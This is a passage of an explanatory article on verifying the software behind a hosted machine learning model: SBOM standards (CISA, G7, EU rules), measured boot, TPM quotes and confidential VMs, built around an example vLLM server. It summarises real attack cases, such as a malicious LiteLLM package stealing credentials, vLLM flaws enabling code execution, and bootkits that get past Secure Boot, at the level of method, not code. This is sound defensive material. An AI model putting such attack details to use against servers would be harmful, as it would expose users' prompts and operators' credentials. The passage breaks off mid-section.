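# Software bills of materials and platform measurements: verifying the software that runs a machine learning model

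## What has to be checked before a model's software can be trusted?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their versions, hashes and dependencies. A platform measurement is a fingerprint of code or configuration that a computer takes, under hardware protection, as it loads that code. SBOMs were developed to find vulnerable components in large programs, and measurements to detect tampering with a machine. Together, they can help remote users find out which software handles their data, which matters for machine learning because most people use models on somebody else's computer.

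A customer of a hosted model sends text and gets text back. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing commercial model services, describes a "trust asymmetry" in which the user cannot see which model runs or how, and the provider can save money by quietly substituting a smaller one. Users also have difficulty seeing what happens to their prompts. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reported an experiment by the security company Dragos, which seeded two million prompts with canary tokens, unique strings that raise an alarm when somebody uses them elsewhere. The tokens exposed breaches at three providers, theft of prompts, and providers that ignored customers' "zero data retention" settings. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many model hosts, reported that it then dropped three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution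 (*Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026).

Some auditors have tried testing only the model's answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that sends a fraction of its requests to a cheaper substitute. No single answer reveals this, and when rival tests had to tolerate the same legitimate variation in settings, they had zero power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites a demonstration that a provider can fine-tune a weaker model to fool such tests. No test of the answers can show who else read the prompt. Canary tokens can, but only after the prompt has leaked and someone has used the token. To know before a leak happens, a user needs evidence from the server itself.

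People other than users also need the software to be verified. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes the model owner, who wants to keep the weights (the model's trained parameters) secret, from the data owner, who wants to keep prompts and answers secret. The service provider wants to assure both that it cannot see this information. An auditor, who may be none of these, wants to know that the model being tested is the one in service.

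### One server, layer by layer

The running example is a single machine with an Intel Xeon 6767P host processor and one NVIDIA B200 GPU, the parts listed for a test server in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). The machine runs Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. The inference server, which loads the weights and answers requests, is vLLM 0.22, packaged in a container (a bundle of a program and the files it needs). The model and the container both run inside a confidential virtual machine, which the processor shields from the host.

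| Layer | On the example server | What a malicious or outdated version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Processor microcode; OVMF, the virtual machine's boot firmware | Run before everything else and falsify the record of what follows |
| Bootloader | The program that selects and starts a kernel | Start the wrong kernel, or start the right one with its protections off |
| Kernel | Linux 7.0.9 | Read the memory of every program, prompts included |
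| Root filesystem | Ubuntu 24.04.3, with its libraries and start-up scripts | Start a hidden logging service or remote login beside the model |
| Container | The image that holds vLLM | Swap in a doctored vLLM, or carry a library with a known hole |
| Python packages | The libraries that vLLM depends on | Steal keys and passwords as soon as Python starts |
| Inference server | vLLM 0.22 | Log prompts, or let a crafted request run an attacker's code |
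| GPU firmware and driver | B200 firmware; NVIDIA driver 595.71.05 | Expose data in GPU memory, or corrupt the computation |
| Weights | Qwen3.5-9B, with its tokenizer and configuration files | Answer as a different or secretly altered model |

The lower layers come first because each layer starts the next, so a bad bootloader undermines any assurance about the kernel. But the upper layers change more often, and several of the failures in 2026 happened there.

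LiteLLM is a gateway that many AI applications install as a Python package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that on 24 March an attacker uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, where they stayed for about 40 minutes. The code searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords and sent them to a domain that LiteLLM did not own. LiteLLM's source code on GitHub was unaffected, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. The company believes the compromise began with Trivy, a tool it used for security scanning. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes how attackers also exploited exposed LiteLLM installations already in service to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

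The inference server can also be vulnerable. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-22778* describes a flaw in vLLM from version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. An attacker who sent an invalid image got back an error message containing a memory address, which reduced the possibilities the attacker had to guess among for the server's memory layout from four billion to about eight. Combined with a fault in a JPEG2000 image decoder, this let the attacker run code on the server, even if its operator didn't know about the decoder. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778*, the attack needs the decoder fault, which has its own entry, CVE-2025-9951.

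Model weights come with other files that also have to be checked. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, two files in vLLM overrode the user's instruction not to run code shipped with a model, so a malicious model repository could run its own code. The flaw was present from version 0.10.1 until it was fixed in 0.18.0. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes subtler risks. An adapter, a small add-on set of weights, can change a model's behaviour while the base weights stay the same. A doctored tokenizer, which cuts text into units for the model, can alter how dangerous strings reach it.

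The example server's vLLM 0.22 is newer than both fixes, if it really is vLLM 0.22.

### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

To check that condition remotely, a verifier needs a short way to identify a large file. A cryptographic hash function H turns an input x of any length into a fixed-length output H(x), called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated one. No known method of finding a different file with a given digest is much better than trying about 2²⁵⁶ candidates, which is infeasible. The example's weights, nine billion parameters at one byte each, take up roughly nine gigabytes, but a 32-byte digest is enough to identify them. Because the weights are public, anyone can download them and compute the digest independently.

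A digest identifies a file, but a digital signature is needed to show who approved it. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature over the digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. After its incident, LiteLLM published SHA-256 digests of the past releases that it had compared with its source code, and it now signs its container images.

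Software bills of materials and platform measurements identify code, but they don't show whether it is safe. A signed program can still have many vulnerabilities. An attacker who steals the right credentials can also make malicious code look official, as may have happened in the LiteLLM case, where early evidence pointed to a maintainer's hijacked account.

It also matters which component computes the digest. If the server's kernel hashed itself, a malicious kernel could report the digest of a good one. So the layer below has to measure the kernel before it starts, and the same reasoning applies to that layer in turn. In *RFC 9334*, the internet engineering community's reference architecture for remote attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give an example in which read-only boot code measures the bootloader and the bootloader measures the kernel. Nothing measures the read-only code.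 Such a component is called a root of trust, and a verifier accepts it because its manufacturer vouches for it.

On the example server, one chain ends at the Intel processor and a separate one ends at the NVIDIA GPU. Checking stops at these two roots by choice, which carries risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if a root's private signing key leaks, or if the root measures incorrectly, an attacker can forge the whole report.

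### What a confidential virtual machine adds

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and the program that runs it, the hypervisor, can ordinarily read everything inside. According to Asad and Grunseid, during inference this exposes the prompt, the generated text, the model's working memory of the conversation and the weights, all of which are unencrypted in the host's memory.

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the guest's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protects the processor side of the example server. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU and its link to the processor. According to *OTRO* (2026), Meta, Microsoft and Google are building confidential inference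 services on this kind of hardware because methods that compute on encrypted data are still too slow for interactive use.

Asad and Grunseid compared runs with protection on and off on the same machine. Protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% when serving was well configured, and by 30 to 40% when stock software ran with avoidable settings. They assumed that the security guarantee held, and they did not time attestation or start-up.

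This hardware also shortens the list of things to check. The host's operating system and hypervisor can still switch off the virtual machine, but they should no longer be able to read it, so a user does not need to check their versions. The user still has to check the layers inside the virtual machine, the processor and the GPU.

Attestation may not cover all of those layers. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) orders attestation by depth, from the processor to the firmware, the guest's kernel and then everything above it. According to the paper, the attestations in use, in their most basic form, concentrate on the processor and firmware and describe only the state at launch. Tenants often learn little or nothing about the code that runs inside. On the example server, such an attestation would leave out the kernel, the container, vLLM and the weights,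 which make up most of the table, so knowing that the server runs in a confidential virtual machine would not show that those layers had been checked.

### Who gives evidence and who relies on it

Remote attestation is the process by which a machine proves to a distant party what software it loaded. Birkholz and colleagues divide the work into roles:

- The *attester* produces evidence about itself. Here it is the example server. Since the processor and the GPU each have their own root of trust, it is a composite device, and a verifier has to appraise both parts. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI, works this way: one signed report from the processor contains the boot measurements, and a separate check confirms a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode.
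- The *verifier* compares the evidence with what it expects and issues a result.
- The *relying party* acts on the result. It may be a user about to send a prompt, or a model owner about to release the key that decrypts secret weights.
- An *endorser*, usually a manufacturer, vouches for the hardware. For the example server that means Intel and NVIDIA.
- A *reference value provider* supplies the measurements that approved software should produce. Whoever builds the server's software image is the natural candidate.

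One party can hold several roles. A cautious user might run the verifier on a laptop and rely on nobody else's judgement. If an operator also supplies the reference values for its own server, a match proves only that the server runs what the operator says it runs. With an open-weight model, there is no secret key to withhold, but the relying party can withhold the prompt instead.

### What should be there and what was loaded

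An SBOM lists what should be in the software, which is half of what the user needs to know; a measurement covers the other half. For the example server, the SBOM would name vLLM 0.22 and, if it is thorough, the image decoder underneath, so that a reader could look both up in a vulnerability database. But an operator can publish a flawless SBOM and run something else. Even if the operator is honest, the SBOM may describe the source code while the compiled program differs from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that whoever controls the build can add functions that don't appear in the source.

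A measurement records what the machine loaded. It is much harder to fake than a software bill of materials, but it is nearly useless on its own, because a 32-byte string doesn't show which decoder the software includes or whether that decoder is five years old. To interpret the measurement, the verifier needs a reference value to compare it with and needs to know what software produced that value.

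NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) shows that software can match its approved measurement and still be vulnerable. The company offers confidential inference and publishes the code, dependencies and configuration of its servers so that anyone can verify what is running. In November 2026 an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, an inference server like vLLM, to run code on one of those machines, and could have watched users' requests there, including confidential ones. The flaw was in SGLang itself, so a measurement of the approved software would have matched. Once such a flaw is public, though, the component list shows which software images contain the vulnerable version, and the measurements show which machines are still running them.

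## What does a software bill of materials contain?

A component list may give only names or enough detail to identify individual files. The closest thing to an international agreement on its contents is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with seventeen partner agencies on 29 July 2026. It replaces a shorter version that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) issued in 2021. It sets out seventeen data fields, nine about the list itself and eight about each component.

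| Field | What it records | In the 2021 version? |
|---|---|---|
| **About the list** | | |
| SBOM author | Who made the list | Yes |
| Author signature | A digital signature by that author | New |
| Data format name | The format of the file, such as SPDX or CycloneDX | New |
| Data format version | Which version of that format | New |
| Generation context | The stage of the software's life at which the author made the list | New |
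| Timestamp | When the author last changed the list | Yes |
| Tool name | The program that generated the list | New |
| Tool version | Which version of that program | New |
| SBOM version | Which revision of the list this is | New |
| **About each component** | | |
| Name | What its producer calls it | Yes |
| Producer | Who created it | Yes, as "supplier name" |
| Version | Which release it is | Yes |
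| Identifiers | Keys for looking it up in databases | Yes, as "other unique identifiers" |
| License | The terms for using it | New |
| Dependency relationship | Which other components it needs | Yes |
| Hash value | The digest of its program file | New |
| Hash algorithm | How the author computed that digest | New |

### The fields a verifier needs

The 2021 minimum did not tie a component to particular bytes. An entry for "vLLM 0.22" named a release, and anyone could give a doctored copy the same name. With a component hash value, a verifier who has the file can compute its digest and compare it with the listed value. The algorithm needs its own field because a verifier can't tell from the digest alone which function produced it. SHA-256 and SHA3-256, for instance, both produce 256-bit digests, but the digests differ for the same file. If the author has no access to the file, CISA wants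 the entry to state that the hash is unknown.

The dependency relationship records that one component needs another to operate. These entries form a graph that a reader can follow from the finished product down to its smallest library. NTIA asked only for the top level of that graph, the components that the software uses directly. CISA now asks for all components, including the dependencies of dependencies. The difference would have mattered for the JPEG2000 decoder that helped attackers break into older versions of vLLM. Because an operator doesn't choose the decoder directly, a top-level list for the container could name vLLM and omit the decoder. CISA's own test is that recipients should be able to conclude that a new vulnerability doesn't affect them if the component is not on their list, but that conclusion is reliable only if the list is complete.

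The author's signature shows who issued the list and that nobody has altered it since. The author doesn't have to be the company that made the software, since a hosting company could scan somebody else's container and sign the result. The signature gives the verifier somebody to hold responsible for errors in the list, but it doesn't guarantee that the list is accurate.

CISA asks SBOM authors to say whether a missing item is unknown to them or being withheld, a distinction the 2021 version did not make. A verifier might reasonably refuse to go further if an operator withholds the hash of its inference server, but if the hash is unknown, the verifier may be able to get the file and compute it.

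Component identifiers help when names are ambiguous. The common ones are CPE, which vulnerability databases use, and the package URL, or purl, which gives a package's source, name and version in one line. CISA also accepts identifiers computed from the software's content, such as the Software Hash Identifier. These content-based identifiers are the most useful for verification, because relabelling a file doesn't change them.

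### SPDX, CycloneDX and an invented example

CISA's fields define what information to include, and the file format determines exactly how it is encoded. The two widely used formats are SPDX, an ISO standard, and CycloneDX, a standard from the industry body Ecma International. CISA dropped a third format, SWID tags, because few tools support it.

The two formats contain much the same information but organise it differently. In SPDX 2.3, each component is a "package" with a list of "checksums", and separate "relationships" connect pairs of packages, for example by stating that one depends on another. CycloneDX calls the checksums "hashes" and lists each component's dependencies under "dependsOn". A CycloneDX file can contain its own signature, whereas the signature for an SPDX 2.3 file usually covers the whole file and is kept separately. The SPDX project has shown where each of the older NTIA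 fields fits in its format. CISA tells organisations to accept any widely used format, and the choice makes little difference for checking a server.

The fragment below is an invented CycloneDX list for the example server's inference container. Its layout follows a sample in the documentation of BAUER GROUP, a company preparing for the EU's rules. The digests, the image library and the decoder are placeholders.

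```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-11-30T09:00:00Z",
    "lifecycles": [{ "phase": "build" }],
    "component": {
      "type": "container",
      "bom-ref": "inference-image",
      "name": "example-inference-server",
      "version": "2026.11.30"
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "library",
      "bom-ref": "vllm",
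      "name": "vllm",
      "version": "0.22.0",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/vllm@0.22.0",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b90a..." }]
    },
    {
      "type": "library",
      "bom-ref": "image-lib",
      "name": "example-image-library",
      "version": "4.1.0",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "3fd2..." }]
    },
    {
      "type": "library",
      "bom-ref": "jpeg2000",
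      "name": "example-jpeg2000-decoder",
      "version": "2.5.0",
      "properties": [{ "name": "hash", "value": "unknown" }]
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "inference-image", "dependsOn": ["vllm"] },
    { "ref": "vllm", "dependsOn": ["image-lib"] },
    { "ref": "image-lib", "dependsOn": ["jpeg2000"] }
  ]
}
```

Suppose a researcher announces a flaw in version 2.5.0 of the decoder. A program finds the decoder among the components and follows the dependencies up through the image library and vLLM to the container. A list of only top-level dependencies would have ended at vLLM, so the search would have missed the decoder.

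The decoder has no hash because, in this example, its code is inside the image library's compiled file, so the author had no separate file to hash. This is common with Python packages that bundle code written in other languages. The image library's digest still covers the decoder's bytes, but a reader can't use it to confirm that the decoder is version 2.5.0.

The fragment leaves out the author, signature, tool, producers and licences, all of which CISA's minimum includes. It also leaves out nearly all the components, since a real inference container holds hundreds.

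### Before, during and after the build

CycloneDX records the generation context in the "lifecycles" entry shown in the fragment. CISA accepts general labels ("before build", "build" and "after build") and more specific ones. The label matters because several honestly produced lists for the same container can differ.

An author who works *before the build* has the source code and the files that declare its dependencies. Those files may allow any version of the image library from 4.0 onward, so the author can't tell from them which version the build will fetch. The author also can't hash the finished program, because it doesn't exist yet. A list made at this stage can also miss an attack that changes only the published package, as in the LiteLLM case.

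*During the build*, the build tool can record and hash the specific version of each component it fetches. Of the four kinds of list, this one is usually the easiest to connect to a measurement, because it describes the same run that produced the image. However, the reader has to trust the machine that ran the build.

*After the build*, a scanning tool opens the finished image and tries to identify its contents. Anyone with a copy of the image can do this, including a verifier who doesn't trust the builder. Scanners rely heavily on the metadata included with packages, so they can miss the decoder in the example if the image library has no record of it.

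A list made from a *running system* can include components added later, such as a plug-in the server downloaded at startup, but it may omit programs that haven't been started yet. The tool that makes the list runs on the machine it describes, so a malicious kernel can hide components from the tool.

An SBOM can also go out of date. CISA wants a new one for every build or release, and a revised one whenever the author finds a mistake. A new build will normally change the software's measurement too, so an SBOM from an earlier build is a poor guide to the current measurement. For hosted software, CISA concedes that such frequent SBOMs may overwhelm both the software's producer and its operator, and suggests that an automated interface could supply snapshots instead.

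### Where the list and the measurement fail to meet

Three provisions in CISA's document make it difficult for a verifier to compare the digests in an SBOM directly with the platform's measurements.

CISA defines the hash value as the digest of an "executable component artifact", meaning the program file of a single component. A platform often measures something larger, such as a whole disk image, and nobody can calculate the larger digest from the smaller ones. Knowing the digests H(*a*) and H(*b*) of two files, for example, is not enough to compute H(*a*‖*b*), the digest of the two files joined together. Computing the digest of a disk image requires the files themselves, in the right order, along with everything else the image contains.

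The definition is also awkward for Python software. A package like vLLM typically arrives as an archive, which an installer unpacks into many files, and the archive's digest doesn't match the digest of any of them. BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, had a similar wording problem in its SBOM guideline. In September 2024 it replaced the hash of the "executable" component with the hash of the "deployable" one. According to FOSSA, a company that sells SBOM tools, the guideline also requires authors to state whether each component is executable and whether it is an archive. These labels at least tell a verifier what kind of file the author hashed.

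CISA also lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code, even security-relevant ones such as configuration files. On the example server, the omitted files could include the tokenizer, the weights and the configuration file that makes the inference server log requests. Two servers could then have identical SBOMs even if only one recorded every prompt. If the logging setting is part of the disk image, measurements of the two servers' images would differ, but a reader could not tell why from the SBOMs.

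CISA treats the accuracy and completeness of the list as outside the document's scope. It suggests that recipients use binary analysis tools or open-source repositories to look for components the author missed. It also removed a 2021 provision on tolerating mistakes, because tools have improved and recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate". This seems optimistic, since real SBOMs still contain errors and better tools don't stop an author from leaving something out on purpose.

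### What the G7 adds for AI

CISA's seventeen fields apply to AI software as they do to any other, but CISA adds nothing specific to models and refers readers to a separate document. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, through which the seven countries' cyber agencies work with the European Commission, wrote that document, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. It came out on 12 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. Its fifty elements supplement the general SBOM fields and fall into seven clusters:

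- *Metadata* describes the list itself, with nearly the same fields as CISA's.
- *System level properties* cover the AI system as a whole, including its components, its intended use and how data moves between its parts and outside services.
- *Models* cover each model's name, version, producer, hash, training, licence and lineage.
- *Datasets properties* cover the content, origin, sensitivity and hash of the data behind a model.
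- *Infrastructure* covers the software and hardware that the system needs in order to run.
- *Security properties* cover protective controls, certifications and links to known vulnerabilities.
- *Key performance indicators* cover security benchmarks and operating figures such as uptime.

The infrastructure cluster is the most relevant to a platform measurement, and it has only two elements. One links to a hardware bill of materials, if the system has one. The other lists the infrastructure software that delivers and runs the AI system, and the G7's examples include firmware and runtime environments. On the example server, this element could list the OVMF boot firmware, the NVIDIA driver and the GPU's firmware, which a list of the inference container alone would omit because they sit outside it. The cluster has no hash field of its own, but the general fields still apply, so an author can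 attach CISA's component hash to each entry. The G7 document doesn't state this explicitly.

The G7 document defines the model hash, like CISA's hash, as the digest of an "executable component artifact". Read strictly, this would exclude weights, because they are numbers that a program loads. But the example beside the definition is the hash of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so the working group surely meant to include them.

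Even on that reading, an author has to choose what to hash. A model such as Qwen3.5-9B comes with a tokenizer and configuration files, and its weights may be split across several files. The author could hash each file, hash all of them together in some order, or hash only the weights. Two honest authors could publish different digests for the same model, and the document doesn't specify which to use. If an author hashes only the weights, the digest will stay the same even if someone alters the tokenizer. The rest of the document might not reveal the change either, because it lists only the tokenizer's type, which could also stay the same.

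The G7's dependency field is broader than CISA's. It can record that one component is largely derived from another, as well as that one includes another. For example, an operator might keep vLLM 0.14.0 and copy the security fix from 0.14.1 into it. The server would look vulnerable from its version number, but the operator could use this kind of entry to report that it was not.

Another element, system data usage, can link to documentation on what the service logs and whether it uses data to improve the model. This documentation is useful to users worried about what happens to their prompts, but it is the operator's own account, and the SBOM provides no way to check it.

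### Who has to produce an SBOM?

Neither document is binding. CISA writes that its minimum elements "do not create new requirements", and the G7 group calls its elements "not mandatory". In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cyber agency, ANSSI, expects the G7 text to change as AI develops.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (full text on EUR-Lex) requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements" to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. The list must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". This was the standard in 2021, and it would not include the decoder in the example. The Act's definition of an SBOM, as Springlex (2024) reproduces it, refers to "details and supply chain relationships" and doesn't mention hashes. Manufacturers that breach the Act's essential requirements risk fines of up to €15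 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The SBOM belongs in the product's technical documentation. A market surveillance authority can request it by giving reasons if it needs the SBOM to check compliance. Manufacturers don't have to publish the SBOM or show it to customers, so the Act doesn't give remote verifiers access to it.

The Act entered into force in December 2024, but most of its obligations, including the SBOM requirement, do not apply until 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives this date, as does Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which covers the Commission's July 2026 guidance. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. A product that reaches the market before the 2027 date needs an SBOM only if its manufacturer substantially modifies it afterwards.

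The Commission may also specify what an SBOM must contain and in what format. According to FOSSA, it had not done so as of September 2026. FOSSA considers the German guideline the most concrete public reference until it does. BSI wrote that guideline to give manufacturers early notice of the kind of requirements the Act will impose, but it isn't binding.

It is less clear how far the Act covers hosted model services. It covers a product's "remote data processing" if the manufacturer designed the processing software, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. A phone app that relies on its maker's own model server seems to fit this definition. A model that customers call from their own software, with no accompanying product, fits less easily. The Act plainly covers much of the software that runs beneath a model when a company sells that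 software in the EU, because its list of "important products" includes boot managers, operating systems, hypervisors and container runtimes.

US federal rules on software security have become looser. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, a White House budget office memorandum of 23 January, Vought (2026) withdrew two earlier memoranda and criticised the first for "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Agencies no longer have to collect security attestations from their software suppliers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). These attestations are declarations about how a supplier develops its software and are unrelated to remote attestation by a machine.

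Agencies may still require suppliers by contract to provide a current SBOM on request. In a footnote, Vought adds that contracts for cloud platforms should specify an SBOM of the "runtime production environment". This is closer than the EU's rule to what the user of a hosted model needs, because it covers the software in service rather than the software as shipped. But each agency decides whether to ask for it, and the supplier still provides the list.

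## How does a machine record what it booted?

Anyone can write a component list, but the record of what a machine loaded has to come from the machine itself. In a measured boot, each boot stage records a digest of the next stage before running it. On PCs and many servers, the digests go into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a security chip, or a firmware or software equivalent, that stores measurements and signs reports of them. The example server instead uses registers in its Intel processor, which follow the same rule as the TPM's registers.

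### From reset to kernel

The rules for PCs come from the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023). A normal start goes like this:

1. The machine resets, and the processor begins with a small block of code that only the manufacturer can change. This is the root of trust. The TPM must reset at the same moment, so that its registers start from known values.
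2. The boot block measures the rest of the firmware and runs it.
3. The firmware prepares the memory and loads drivers for the hardware, measuring them as it goes.
4. The firmware picks a disk to boot from, measures the bootloader on it and starts it.
5. The bootloader measures the kernel and the kernel's command line, then starts the kernel.

The measurements go into numbered Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs):

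| PCR | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | Firmware code from the machine's manufacturer |
| 1 | Configuration of the machine |
| 2 and 3 | Code and configuration of other drivers, such as those on add-in cards |
| 4 and 5 | Code and configuration of the boot manager |
| 6 | Whatever the manufacturer chooses |
| 7 | Secure Boot policy |
| 8 to 15 | Whatever the operating system's supplier chooses |

Separate registers let a verifier be strict about some layers and lenient about others. For example, a new network card may change PCR 2 but does not change PCR 0.

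If the firmware fails to measure something early on, it has to extend an error value into PCRs 0 to 7. Otherwise, code that runs later could record measurements that make the boot look clean.

### The extend rule

Software can't write a value of its choice into any of these boot registers. It can only ask the TPM to *extend* a register with a new measurement, and the TPM then computes

PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

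where ‖ joins two strings end to end. The register stays the length of one digest, however many measurements go into it.

To erase its own entry, malware would have to make the register hold G, the value from a clean boot. Since the only available operation is extending, it would need to find a measurement *m* for which H(PCR_old ‖ *m*) = G, and finding an input that produces a chosen digest is infeasible. Resetting the register would remove the entry, but that requires restarting the machine, and the boot block then starts measuring again from the beginning.

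Reordering the measurements fails too. Extending a register that holds P with A and then B gives H(H(P ‖ A) ‖ B), while extending it with B and then A gives H(H(P ‖ B) ‖ A), an unrelated value. Even on an untampered machine, the firmware therefore has to make its measurements in the same order at every start, or the register's final value will change even though the software hasn't.

### Replaying a three-event log

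A register value alone doesn't show which measurements produced it. The machine therefore keeps an event log, an ordered list of the measurements with a description of each. The log is stored in ordinary memory, where malware can edit it, but a verifier can detect edits by replaying the log.

This example uses one register and three events, although a real machine would spread the events over several registers. The digests of the approved firmware, bootloader and kernel are *f*, *b* and *k*.

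| Event | Digest in the log | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | | P₀ = 000…0 |
| Firmware | *f* | P₁ = H(P₀ ‖ *f*) |
| Bootloader | *b* | P₂ = H(P₁ ‖ *b*) |
| Kernel | *k* | P₃ = H(P₂ ‖ *k*) |

The machine sends the verifier the log and a signed copy of the register. The verifier starts from P₀, applies the log's three digests in turn and gets P₃. If the signed value is also P₃, the log lists exactly what went into the register, in order. The verifier can then compare *f*, *b* and *k* with its reference values.

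Now suppose the operator installs a kernel that copies every prompt. Its digest is *k′*. The bootloader measures it before running it, so the register ends at P₃′ = H(P₂ ‖ *k′*). The operator has a few ways to respond, none of them any good:

- If the operator sends the true log, the replay matches, but the verifier sees *k′*, which it hasn't approved.
- If the operator sends the old log, the replay gives P₃, but the signed value is P₃′.
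- If the operator deletes the last entry, the replay stops at P₂, which doesn't match either.
- If the operator extends the register with *k* as well, it becomes H(P₃′ ‖ *k*), which is no closer to P₃.

The operator might also replace the bootloader with one that records *k* while loading the bad kernel. But the firmware measures the new bootloader before it runs, so the log must contain an entry *b′* to match the register. The next entry would still be *k*, even though the bad kernel was loaded. A verifier therefore has no reason to trust any entry after one it doesn't recognise.

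### Signed reports and nonces

The TPM's signed report of its registers is called a quote. The TPM signs it with an attestation key, whose private half stays inside the TPM. The verifier needs to know that this key belongs to a real TPM, because otherwise an operator could write a program that signs arbitrary values. *Peacock* (Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier checks this. Each TPM has a second key, the endorsement key, with a certificate from its manufacturer. The verifier checks the certificate and encrypts a secret that only the TPM with that key can decrypt. The endorsement key can't sign quotes, so the verifier must also confirm that the attestation key belongs to the same TPM.

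A quote's signature stays valid after the machine restarts, so an operator could save a quote from a clean boot on Monday, restart with the bad kernel on Tuesday and send Monday's quote to anyone who asks. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the TPM includes it in the data it signs. The verifier rejects Monday's quote on Tuesday because it contains the old nonce.

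Gedela and Yaswanth (2026), in *TPM-Attest*, tested this in a system meant to replace intrusive anti-cheat software in online games. Their server issues a 32-byte nonce that works once and expires after 30 seconds. The server rejected every old report replayed in 100 sessions, all 100 shortened logs, and all 100 reports from software-emulated TPMs, which lack a manufacturer's certificate. Gedela and Yaswanth scripted these attacks against their own design, which they had built to stop them, so the results mostly show that the code works as intended. Generating a quote took about two seconds on their desktop PC, which is slow for a check before every prompt but fine for one at the start of a session.

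The nonce shows that the TPM signed the report recently. The boot that the report describes may have happened months ago.

### Secure Boot is a different check

People often confuse measured boot with Secure Boot, in which the firmware checks the signature on each piece of boot code against a list of accepted keys and refuses to run code that fails. Measured boot only records the code, so the malicious kernel in the example would start normally. The only consequence would be that a verifier could find out and withhold its data.

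Code can pass Secure Boot and still fail a check of its measurement. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) reports on eleven old shims (small programs that start a larger bootloader) that Microsoft had signed and that contained known vulnerabilities, some of them a decade old. The shims came from Linux distributions, diagnostic tools and other products, but an attacker could copy one to any machine that trusted Microsoft's certificate for third-party boot software, even if the machine had never used those products, and use it to run unsigned code. Microsoft revoked the shims on 9 June 2026, about four months after ESET reported them, but machines that haven't installed the update will still accept them.

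On a machine with measured boot, the firmware should extend PCR 4 with the old shim's digest. Although the shim's signature is valid, its digest doesn't match the verifier's reference value, so the verifier would reject the machine even before the revocation.

BlackLotus is a bootkit, malware that starts before the operating system, and it gets past Secure Boot. According to Microsoft, attackers with administrative or physical access do this by rolling back to an older boot manager that lacks a security fix. Microsoft's guide for investigators shows that installing BlackLotus adds two components to the boot, and that both appear in Windows's measured boot logs. Investigators following the guide compare logs from different starts of the same machine. A remote verifier should also replay the log against a quote, because malware that controls the kernel could edit a log file.

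Conversely, Secure Boot will block a kernel that an operator compiles but doesn't get signed, even if every verifier has approved its digest.

Both methods examine code as it loads, so neither detects malware that later alters that code in memory. Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues describe bootkits that redirect firmware functions in this way. Their prototype adds a monitor to the firmware that logs calls to those functions and uses the TPM to protect the log. They report that it detected four known bootkits, including BlackLotus. The monitor has to load before the malware, so it must be built into the firmware image.

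### Do real systems measure what they should?

Replaying a log can show that it matches what the machine measured, but not that the machine measured everything. If a bootloader never measures the kernel's command line, the command line affects neither the log nor the register, so the replay still succeeds. The Trusted Computing Group sets rules for PCRs 0 to 7 but leaves PCRs 8 to 15 to operating-system suppliers, many of whom document very little.

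In *TPMSpy*, Lacko and Švenda (2026) built a tool to observe this from outside the machine. They ran each operating system in an ordinary virtual machine, with a software TPM as a separate program on the host. TPMSpy sits between the two and copies every command the virtual machine sends to its TPM. It changes nothing inside the virtual machine, and malware there can't send the TPM a command without TPMSpy capturing it. Lacko and Švenda then compared the captured commands with the machine's own event log and, for Linux, with the published documentation.

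They focused on systemd, the program that starts services on Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora and most other large Linux distributions. They started each version from 245 to 258, released between 2020 and 2025, 1,000 times on the NixOS distribution. They also captured Ubuntu 24, Fedora 41 to 43 and Windows 11.

For the early stages of the boot, the captured commands agreed with the logs. The problems came later:

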